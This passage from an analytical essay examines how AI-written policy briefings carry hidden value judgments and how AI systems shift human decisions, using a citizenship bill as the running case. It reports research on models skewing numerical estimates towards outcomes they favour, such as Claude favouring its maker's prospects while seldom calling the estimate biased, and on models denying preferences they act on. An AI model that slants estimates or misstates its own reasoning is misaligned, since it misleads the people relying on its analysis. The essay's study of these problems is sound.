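The total is 5s − 2, where s is the weight given to non-citizens, so the reform produces a net gain only if s exceeds 0.4. The result ranges from a net loss of 2 if non-citizens don't count at all (s = 0) to a net gain of 3 if they count fully (s = 1).

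A weight of 0 treats the residents as outsiders whose interests parliament may ignore, and a weight of 1 counts their interests as if they were already members. Since the bill is about when they should become members, whoever sets the weight s has answered part of the membership question before anyone votes. It is only part because a parliament can count people's interests without giving them a vote, as it does when it considers tourists' lives in setting a speed limit.

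Following standard practice doesn't avoid the problem. Circular A-4, the US government's 2003 guidance on analysing regulations, told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents". That amounts to setting s = 1 for people who live in the country, which is sensible for air pollution. A model that applied this convention to the citizenship bill would report a gain of 3. If it interpreted "costs to the country" as costs to the country's citizens, it would report a loss of 2. Both readings are defensible, and the officer might never learn which one the model used.

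The briefing could leave s open and report only that the reform produces a net gain if a non-citizen's interests count for more than 0.4 times as much as a citizen's. This is better because each member can apply her own weight, and two members who set it at 0.5 and 1 can vote the same way without settling their disagreement.

The threshold still depends on how the analyst arrived at the 2 and the 5. If she measured gains by what people would pay for them, and non-citizens are poorer than citizens, the 5 might shrink to 2.5 and the threshold would double to 0.8. The formula also includes only two groups. Suppose that relatives abroad, who could join the new citizens, would gain 4 units, and give them a weight t:

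total = 5s + 4t − 2

With t = 0.25, the reform wins if s exceeds 0.2. Leaving the relatives out has the same effect as setting t to 0, but a member can't adjust a weight she doesn't know exists.

Even the wording of the final sentence involves framing. "More than 0.4 of a citizen" sounds easy to satisfy. An equally accurate version is that the reform fails unless citizens count for less than two and a half times as much as their neighbours. Some members will reject the calculation altogether and consider no value of s right. They may believe that people who have lived under the laws for years have a claim to a vote even if that leaves others worse off, or that a country may choose its members without weighing the interests of those it turns down.

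### What weights does a model use?

An officer who asks for a total without specifying s leaves the model to supply a weight. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to discover what weights language models carry. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome, so that the outcome with the higher utility is the one that the model usually picks. For N lives in country X, they used the curve:

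U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b can differ from country to country. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country with the same utility as a single life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life. Lives in Pakistan ranked above lives in China, and lives in China well above those in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having any such preference when someone asks it outright.

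The ratio of ten to one is sensitive to small changes in the data. If two countries have the same a, setting their utilities equal gives:

N(US) / N(Japan) = e^((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a)

The exponential turns modest gaps in b into large ratios. If the two values of b differ by 2.3 times a, ten American lives equal one Japanese life. If they differ by 1.6 times a, about 30% less, five American lives equal one Japanese life. When a differs between countries, the ratio also changes with the number of lives at stake, so there is no single exchange rate.

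Other researchers doubt that models have stable weights at all. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares two ways of measuring how six models value flights, apartments and hotels. In one, the models value each offer separately. In the other, they state what price change would make two offers equally good. The answers should match, since someone who values one flight at $50 more than another should need about $50 in compensation to swap them, but they persistently differed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews tests of this general type and concludes that the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. On that view, the tests can help diagnose how a model behaves, but they are not evidence that it has a stable utility function.

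Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the rankings easy to reproduce but hard to connect with anything else a model does. In seven recent models, a fitted ranking predicted about 94% of held-back choices. The ranked outcomes included saving the lives of people of different nationalities and religions. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know about the prize preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

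So we can't assume that GPT-4o would apply a hidden ten-to-one rate if it wrote the citizenship briefing, because a model's choices can be orderly within one type of question and still not carry over to another. But Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences make a model work harder, while the officer needs to know whether they affect its calculations. She can't look up the model's value of s, because the model may not have a fixed one. Asking the model what weight it used is also a poor check. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that the trade-offs researchers infer from a model's choices describe its later actions substantially better than the trade-offs it states. The safest course is to give the model a value of s or a range of values.

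### Forecasts that lean

Because of inductive risk, values have a part in deciding when the evidence is enough, but they should not change the estimate itself. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would lead to a donation to a good cause if the estimate came out above a certain number, and to a bad one otherwise. In other runs, the researchers reversed the rule. The bet has no bearing on how many spots giraffes have, so the estimates should have been the same under both rules.

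Most models' estimates moved towards the answer that would send money to the good cause. In one run of Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would get the money if the model's estimate of the total number of giraffe spots was below 40 million. The summary of the model's reasoning starts with 54 million, then lowers the number of spots per giraffe several times, from 450 to about 300, and ends at 36 million. Along the way, it describes 48 million as an honest answer "regardless of how the question is framed".

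In a more realistic test, models estimated the probability that the AI bubble would burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but seldom described the estimate as biased.

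Betley and colleagues say that many of the biases were small, and that their results can't rank the companies fairly, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. They also didn't test forecasts for governments. But in the citizenship briefing, a prompt about whether the naturalisation offices could cope with a bill "to give long-term residents the vote sooner" mentions a morally loaded outcome that depends on the answer, much as the bet did. If the model is biased towards the reform, its estimate of "70% likely" may be too high.

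This makes Jeffrey's plan of reporting probabilities less secure. If the reported probability already reflects the model's values, a member who carefully applies her own values won't have accounted for the model's. The officer can easily test for this by asking for the offices' capacity at various numbers of applications, without mentioning the bill, and comparing the answers. Telling a model to be fair may also help, but not reliably. In another of the experiments, which asked AI agents to grade answers, that instruction removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

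### The summary

Most members read only the summary, so whoever writes it decides which arguments they see. A Washington Post test in June 2026 gives some idea of what models keep when space is short. The newspaper asked six models political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), the test used more than two dozen questions, based on methods developed by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. The results below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

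| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The differences at the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance on a few questions, but those in the middle could be. GPT-5.5's one purely right-leaning answer made up 3% of its total, so there were about thirty questions, and the gap between Claude and Grok in the first column is a single answer. The word limit also matters, because a model that gives one side in 30 words might give both in twelve pages. The test is therefore a better guide to the opening lines of a summary than to the whole briefing.

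Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced, but they are balanced in different ways. Gemini nearly always gave both positions, while almost three-quarters of Grok's answers gave only one, with the left slightly ahead overall. A hundred of Grok's answers might look fairly even together, but that doesn't help a member of parliament who reads one briefing on one bill, even if a briefing on another bill would have leaned the other way.

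Giving both sides is usually the better policy for a parliament, but it also involves a value judgment, because someone must decide which two positions to present. On the citizenship bill, the main parties might see five years and ten years as both sides, but members who would grant citizenship after one year, or never, would think the summary had left them out.

### Recommending an answer

Caputo wants AI to stop before this stage, but a member can reach it by typing "So which should I vote for?" In a longer 2025 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden examined what happens when people ask AI for a decision. They told two models from that period, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to act as a Supreme Court justice and write an opinion beginning with "yes" or "no" on questions from two recently decided cases. One, from *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*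 (2022), was whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb are unconstitutional. The other, from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), was whether to overrule an earlier decision that let universities consider race in admissions.

The models answered each question under four instructions. The first specified no method of interpretation. The second was to answer as a liberal "living constitutionalist", who allows the Constitution's meaning to develop over time. The third was to answer as an originalist, who follows what the public understood the text to mean when it became law. The fourth was also to answer as an originalist, but with the added guidance that the original meaning is often unclear and that precedent and moral reasoning can then fill the gap.

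The two models agreed on all eight prompts. They upheld abortion rights and affirmative action under the first two instructions but overturned both under the short originalist instruction. Under the longer originalist instruction, they upheld abortion rights, but the article reports the affirmative action result inconsistently. According to its results table, both models ended affirmative action, but according to the text, they kept it. When Coan and Surden then gave the models standard arguments against their decisions, the models reversed every one.

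The agreement between the models is less reassuring than it sounds, because it may reflect shared training more than a sound argument. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. Shared training may also explain why both models decided against affirmative action when given the short originalist instruction. Coan and Surden report a fairly strong consensus among scholars that affirmative action is compatible with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, and they suggest that the models had linked originalism with conservative politics. Similarly, if an officer asks for "the republican case" for a ten-year rule, meaning the philosophical tradition, a model could answer with the Republican Party's politics instead.

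Coan and Surden present the test as an illustration, not a robust experiment, and two details of their prompts support that caution. The prompts told the models to apply the law as of 1 June 2022, before the Court had overturned either precedent, so a model that followed precedent may only have been following instructions. The abortion counterarguments printed in the article also all supported the same side and ended with a request to "rewrite your decision", which a model could take as an order to change it. Repeating the request with weak arguments would have shown whether the arguments' content mattered.

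Even so, the test shows that a user could get either answer on either question, by persuading the model or by signalling which answer she wanted. Later experiments by Hwang and colleagues and by Betley and colleagues suggest that models newer than GPT-4 are still sensitive to wording and irrelevant cues. Neither group repeated the counterargument test, so their results don't establish how easily a 2026 model would reverse its answer on abortion.

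### The law of conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden conclude from this that value judgments in constitutional interpretation can move from one person or stage to another but can't be eliminated. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment". A judge who hands a case to a model to avoid imposing her own values must still choose the model, the method of interpretation and the wording of the question. Judges already argue about which method to use because the choice can affect the outcome, as it did with the models' answers.

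Value judgments also enter analysis done without a language model. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, describe a 2022 case in which a federal judge in Florida had to decide whether a power over "sanitation" allowed the government to require masks on public transport. She took two senses of the word from dictionaries, cleaning things and keeping them clean, and searched a large database of texts to see which was more common. Cleaning things was more common, so she struck down the mask rule. Other scholars analysed the word's ordinary meaning and reached the opposite conclusion. Pruss and Allen argue that even a language model that perfectly predicted how ordinary people use a word wouldn't help, because applying a legal term to a disputed case is partly a decision about what the law should do.

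Attempts to give models publicly approved values run into the same difficulty. Frazier and Reddie propose comparing the reasoning of models that governments use with that of a panel of the public, chosen by lot. For a model that handles immigration cases, they say the panel should reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts. A panel of voters might reason quite differently, so defining the lottery pool is a decision very like the choice of s.

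The word "conservation" is too strong, however. In physics, the total of a conserved quantity stays the same, but nobody has measured a quantity of judgment, and the amount can surely fall. Officials need much less judgment to apply a rule of "five years' residence" than one of "sufficient ties to the country", even though parliament had to use some when it chose the number. Coan and Surden accept that some constitutional cases are easy. Their argument supports the narrower claim that no tool can settle a hard case without a value judgment entering somewhere.

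A value judgment can also shape an analysis without anyone having considered it. When ChatGPT and Claude disagreed about the governor, each answer depended on whether the model followed the literal words or their purpose. Probably nobody at either company had thought about how a model should read the word "soldier" in the Third Amendment. The choice had consequences, but no one had made it for a reason. If a model sets s at 1 because most reports in its training data did, members will vote on a figure that reflects a moral position no one deliberately chose.

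People can also take back the judgment. When Coan and Surden asked the models for various perspectives on the governor question instead of an answer, both models set out several readings of the amendment for the user to choose between. ChatGPT's included textualist and originalist readings.

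## Does AI analysis change how people weigh values?

When AI only sets out perspectives, as ChatGPT and Claude did for Coan and Surden, its analysis may still change how readers choose. Researchers have tested this on members of the public, judges and university admissions officers, and the effect seems to depend a good deal on who is deciding.

### Two ways to change a vote

A briefing can change what a member expects to happen, or it can change how much she cares about each of the things she expects. Suppose she thinks the five-year rule would raise voting by 10 points and weaken ties to the country by 6 points, on some agreed scale (the numbers are invented). Let w be the number of points of ties she would give up for one point of voting. She supports the reform if 10w > 6, that is, if:

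w > 0.6

Her w is 0.5, so she is against it. If the briefing convinces her that ties would weaken by only 4 points, the threshold falls to 0.4 and she changes her vote. She would also change it if the briefing raised her w to 0.7 without changing either forecast. Someone who saw only her vote couldn't tell whether a forecast or her w had changed.

Analysis is meant to change a member's expectations. If it also changes w, the weights she gives her values, it changes the choice itself, which was supposed to stay with her. That isn't always bad, since on Dewey's view people ought to revise their aims when they see what pursuing them involves. But a member who revises her aims for that reason could say why, and in several of these experiments people didn't know that anything had changed.

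AI can easily affect what people believe. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of twelve faces and asked whether they looked more sad or more happy overall. People switched their answer 32.7% of the time when an AI system then disagreed with them, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Changes in how people weigh values are much harder to detect, because researchers need to know what each person believed when deciding.

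### Risk scores for bail and home loans

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate the two effects. Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About half decided whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest decided on applications for government home-improvement loans.

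Both decisions involve weighing one value against another. The more likely a defendant is to miss his trial or be arrested again, the stronger the case for detaining him, but detention takes away the liberty of someone who hasn't been convicted. A borrower who defaults costs the government money, but the loans exist for people who can't get an affordable one from a bank. In each case, a risk score informs only the first consideration.

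Green and Chen describe these decisions as having two stages. The decider first estimates the risk, then combines that estimate with everything else that matters. Supporters of risk scores assume a score improves the first stage without changing the second. Earlier experiments couldn't test this assumption. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The judges may have given risk more weight, or they may only have changed their estimates of each defendant's risk.

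Green and Chen assigned estimates and decisions to different people, because asking everyone for both would have made even those who saw no score think about risk. Three-quarters of the participants made decisions, and a quarter estimated risks for cases from the same pool. Half of each group saw a score. For each defendant or applicant, Green and Chen used the average estimate from people who saw the score as a proxy for what deciders who saw it believed, and did the same for people who didn't see it.

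| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bail: average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Bail: defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loans: average perceived risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loans: applicants rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The loan results are the striking ones. The score cut perceived risk by more than a third, yet rejections didn't fall (the small rise could be chance). To see what had happened in the second stage, Green and Chen fitted curves relating perceived risk to the odds of a rejection. With r as perceived risk in tens of percentage points:

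without the score: log-odds of rejection = −4.15 + 0.60r

with the score: log-odds of rejection = −3.41 + 0.65r

For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, r is 3. The log-odds of rejection are −2.35 for people who didn't see the score and −1.46 for people who did, which correspond to rejection rates of 8.7% and 18.8%. At the same perceived risk, people who saw the score were about twice as likely to reject the applicant.

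The bail curves have a different shape:

without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r

with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r

The second line is steeper and crosses the first at a perceived risk of about 42%. The score made people more lenient towards defendants below that level and harsher towards those above it.

Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only the estimates. Loan rejections would have fallen to 14.9%, but with the change in weights included, they came to 23.2%. In the bail setting, the change in weights reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between them grew from 5.6 points to 7.5. Participants perceived Black defendants as riskier on average, so fewer of them would have benefited from the extra leniency at lower levels of perceived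 risk.

Participants saw a probability in steps of 10%, with no recommendation, after a tutorial that explained the competing considerations. That is close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists. A parliament that followed his advice would print a figure for the risk of backlogs next to a paragraph about belonging, and the figure might lead members to care more about backlogs. They might not notice the change, since study participants who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

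All of this assumes that one group's risk estimates represent another group's beliefs. The people who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy and the deciders couldn't, so the deciders may have relied on the score less. If they had ignored it completely, rejections would have stayed about the same, as they did for loans, and the fitted curves would wrongly show that deciders had become more cautious. They can't have ignored it completely, because applicants tended to have a better chance of approval the more the score lowered their perceived risk. But partial neglect could account for some of the 8.3 points. Neglect is a less likely explanation of the bail result, since ignoring the score would tend to flatten the line, not steepen it.

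The participants also weren't judges or loan officers. They spent about twenty minutes on the task for three dollars, and their answers didn't affect whether anyone went to jail. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as lay people, sometimes more strongly. Training, habit or having to answer for a decision might still make a difference, and researchers can only find out by studying people who make such decisions for a living.

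### Admissions officers

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university. It measures algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much a person's decision about a case shifts when they see a more favourable algorithmic prediction instead of a less favourable one. If officers admit 40% of applicants when they see the higher prediction and 30% when they see the lower one, algorithmic sensitivity is 10 percentage points. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved a place.

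Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, so Lee and colleagues built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on one year of past admissions and the other on two. Each model ranked the applicants and divided them into ten equal groups, and officers saw the group number as a score from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. A random draw determined which model's score the officer saw, so when the scores differed, it also determined whether the officer saw the better or worse one.

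Which score officers saw made little difference. They admitted about 4.0% of these applicants when they saw the lower score and about 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The gap of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance. The effect also didn't grow steadily as the models disagreed more. The data rule out an effect much above one percentage point, but with so few places, an effect of that size would have meant about a quarter more admissions for applicants whose higher score was shown.

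This result doesn't show that having a score makes no difference, because the officers saw a score for every applicant. Suppose an officer's inclination to admit someone is a + bS + c, where S is the score she sees, b is how strongly she responds to it, and c is the effect of having any score in front of her. Comparing a high score H with a low score L gives:

(a + bH + c) − (a + bL + c) = b(H − L)

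The c drops out, so if a score led officers to pay more attention to grades and less to hardship in every file, the experiment would not detect it. Green and Chen's loan result was mostly an effect of this kind, with participants becoming more cautious at every level of risk. In their bail result, participants responded more strongly to risk itself, and a similar response from the admissions officers should have shown up in b. The admissions experiment is therefore evidence that these officers didn't react as the bail participants did, but it can't show whether they reacted as the loan participants did.

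Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or relied on it but ignored small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, whereas a member of parliament may have little to read on the citizenship bill besides the briefing.

### Judges

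A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge's bail decisions with and without risk scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports its preliminary results. Court staff gave the judge the scores and a bail recommendation only when the case number was even. The judge required no cash bail in 74.8% of cases without the scores (705 of 943) and 74.4% of cases with them (705 of 948). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2024) found that the recommendations didn't make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate.

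According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges who received AI recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Without a comparison group, this figure is not enough to establish deference, because the judges might have made the same decisions anyway.

An unchanged average can hide changes that cancel out, such as more leniency towards low-risk defendants and more harshness towards high-risk ones. Imai and colleagues found some evidence of a similar pattern, though they describe it as only suggestive. The scores may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

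Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores did affect felony sentences in Virginia, according to a summary by Lee and colleagues. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But they were more lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk, and they used the scores less over time. One interpretation is that the judges believed the predictions but still held that youth calls for leniency. If so, the scores changed their beliefs without displacing at least one of their values.

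Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored their sentencing tool. Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of them for *Ghosting the Machine*, and they called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had cut what judges saw to a small box reading either "Additional Information" or "NA". That box could hardly change anyone's values, so the case is weak evidence of what a fuller analysis would do.

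Professionals seem harder to sway than people recruited online, but it isn't clear that this holds for legislators. A judge sets bail week after week and develops a sense of what matters in such cases, whereas a member of parliament might vote on the residence period for citizenship once in a career.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Language models produce arguments as well as numbers, and many people now encounter those arguments while writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested text as they typed and was set to favour one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely as those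 who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to hold the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

Few people have deep convictions about social media. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) tested harder topics in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists three of them, which are standardised testing in education, the death penalty, and the membership question of whether felons should be allowed to vote.

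Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and it occurred even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. The researchers tried warning them, before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased, but Naaman told Scientific American that neither warning helped.

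These experiments measured attitudes to policies, which combine beliefs about facts with the weight people give to different values. Someone might come to support letting felons vote because she now thinks it helps them return to ordinary life, or because she now cares more about equal citizenship. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. If the assistant had worked only by informing people, reading the arguments should have changed opinions about as much. But people may pay closer attention to a point while writing about it, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the suggestions changed how they weigh values.

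The researchers also built these assistants to take sides. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studies how such an assistant changes the way people develop ideas, calls this an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to see. An ordinary assistant would presumably push less hard and less consistently. Still, the Canadian members of parliament who draft speeches with AI are doing something similar to these participants, on subjects they will later vote on.

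AI help with writing can also mislead the reader about the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others judged them without knowing which had been written with AI. The writers seemed more opinionated when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of the false impressions their text gave, but preferred the AI version even after learning of them. This would affect what a legislator believes about other people's values. If constituents use AI to write to her about the citizenship bill, she may conclude that they care about it more than they do.

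### Chatbots with the same facts and different frames

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to hold the facts constant and vary only the framing. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for less spending, one for more, and one was neutral. Participants rated the spending they wanted on a scale from 1 to 8 before and after at least six exchanges.

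| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|
| Argued for less | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Argued for more | +0.18 |

The chatbot that argued for more spending left people 0.43 points above the neutral group, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The one that argued for less had no detectable effect compared with the neutral one. People who talked to the neutral chatbot also wanted slightly less spending afterwards, so discussing the budget may itself have an effect.

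Wise and colleagues present this as evidence that framing alone can change a decision. That is doubtful, because they told two of the chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user as well as to appeal to certain values. The chatbots also wrote their replies during the conversation. A reply arguing that a strong military supports the economy makes a claim about what will happen, which could change users' beliefs as well as how they weigh values. And 178 of the 514 people who signed up dropped out or didn't finish, which could have skewed the groups.

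They also claim that a chatbot can backfire if it appeals to values the user doesn't share. About a third of conservatives (12 of 35) wanted more defence spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for less, but so did about a quarter (9 of 35) of those who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people is too small to support the claim.

Wise and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025) that used openly partisan models. The models shifted people's policy opinions and how they divided a budget, even away from the side they normally supported. Knowing about AI protected people only a little, and recognising the bias hardly helped. The models' influence came mostly from how they framed issues, for example in terms of security or fairness, rather than from special persuasion techniques. This agrees with Williams-Ceci and colleagues' finding on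 warnings, and suggests that telling members of a parliament that a briefing may be slanted may do little to protect them.

### Measuring moral weights directly

The experiment in Lyu, Kim and colleagues' (2026) *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* comes closest to measuring how people weigh values. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that forbid certain harms, and the other from what would produce the most well-being overall. Participants discussed twenty dilemmas with one of the chatbots and gave their own verdict on each dilemma.

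In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two approaches disagree. In the other ten, the act would do too little good to justify it, and both approaches reject it. Comparing the two sets gives a separate estimate of each inclination. Let U be the chance that a person decides by consequences, and D the chance that she rejects the harm on principle when she doesn't. Then:

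share of harmful acts rejected when the approaches agree = U + (1 − U)D

share rejected when they disagree = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts in the first set and three of the ten in the second has a U of 0.6 and a D of 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

Each dilemma states what will happen, so everyone should have the same beliefs about the consequences, and any change in their verdicts should come from a change in how they weigh values. This holds only if people believe the stated outcomes. Lyu and colleagues concede that some people may reject an act because they doubt it would work, and a chatbot could encourage that doubt.

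In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and by 0.98 in their inclination towards consequences. Psychologists usually call a difference above 0.8 a large effect. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the principles, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may only have remembered their answers.

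The second study better tests whether the change carries over. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated eleven proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't been set to discuss, including abortion rights, government surveillance, gun restrictions and tougher interrogation of terrorism suspects. In the statistical analysis, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination towards rules, which lowered their willingness to vote for each policy by 0.22 to 0.50 points on the rating scale. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect on any of them.

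Oddly, the same change turned people against both freer abortion and more surveillance. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to all eleven policies being new. People who think in terms of forbidden acts are wary of doing something wrong themselves, and voting for a change feels more like doing something than leaving the law alone does. On the citizenship bill, the same tendency would favour the ten-year rule simply because it is already the law. The consequence-based chatbot may have had no consistent effect because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

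The policy result is weaker than the result on the dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random but couldn't assign the inclinations, so something else associated with a liking for rules might explain part of its link to voting. The figures also cover only the chatbot's influence on voting through that inclination, not its whole effect. The treatment was also intense. In the first study, each person had about 49 exchanges with a chatbot committed to a single moral theory. Few members of parliament would spend that long with a briefing, though a heavy AI user like Germany's digital minister might have as many exchanges in a week.

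Few of the other experiments tested whether their effects lasted. Wise and colleagues mention that some effects in a large persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) lasted for weeks. Even a short-lived effect could change a law if a parliament has a week to decide.

### Legislators

No one in these experiments considered a constitutional or membership question that they had the power to settle. The judges and admissions officers had real authority, but only over individual cases under rules made by others, and they were looking at scores. The people who considered abortion rights and voting rights for felons with a language model were members of the public, and their answers were not binding.

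*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) comes closer to a parliamentary setting by evaluating six models as political advisers on real bills from the Romanian legislature. But it tests the models' reasoning, not how their advice affects legislators. Experiments on citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to deliberate on public questions, would also help, since some assemblies have considered constitutional changes.

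Legislators could be more or less resistant than the public. Their parties, voters and long-held positions discourage them from changing their minds, but they also decide on many subjects they know little about. This is hard to test, partly because there are so few legislators. Lee and colleagues had 14,305 applicants on whom their models disagreed. If a parliament of 600 gave each half of its members a different version of the citizenship briefing, the two halves' votes would have to differ by about eight percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, though a much smaller difference could decide a close vote.

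## When does influence stop a choice from being people's own?

A briefing that affected nobody's thinking would be useless, so members can't object to influence as such. If a forecast of backlogs persuades a member to vote against the five-year rule, the briefing has informed her, but many people would say someone had steered her if a flattering headline persuaded her instead. The headline may be as true as the forecast, so accuracy alone doesn't separate informing from steering.

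### The same outcome in different words

The clearest cases of steering come from psychology experiments. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the certain option, 400 people would die, while the gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

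The two versions describe the same programmes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the starting point from which people count. Each extra life saved adds a little less to people's satisfaction than the one before, and each extra death adds a little less to their distress. A square-root curve has this shape and makes the effect easy to calculate:

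certain option, counting lives saved: √200 ≈ 14.1

gamble, counting lives saved: ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2

certain option, counting deaths: −√400 = −20

gamble, counting deaths: −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3

Someone with this curve prefers certainty when she counts lives saved and the gamble when she counts deaths. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

Political scientists call this equivalence framing, because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. For example, saying that the reform produces a net gain if a non-citizen counts for more than 0.4 of a citizen is equivalent to saying that it does so if a citizen counts for less than 2.5 non-citizens. If a member would vote differently depending on which version she read, no fact or value could justify the difference. Printing both versions would at least let her notice that the wording was affecting her vote.

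### Different true considerations

In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a newspaper can present as a question of free speech or of public safety. Both descriptions are fair, but they aren't equivalent. Someone who stops supporting the rally after reading about the danger of violence has a reason for changing her mind.

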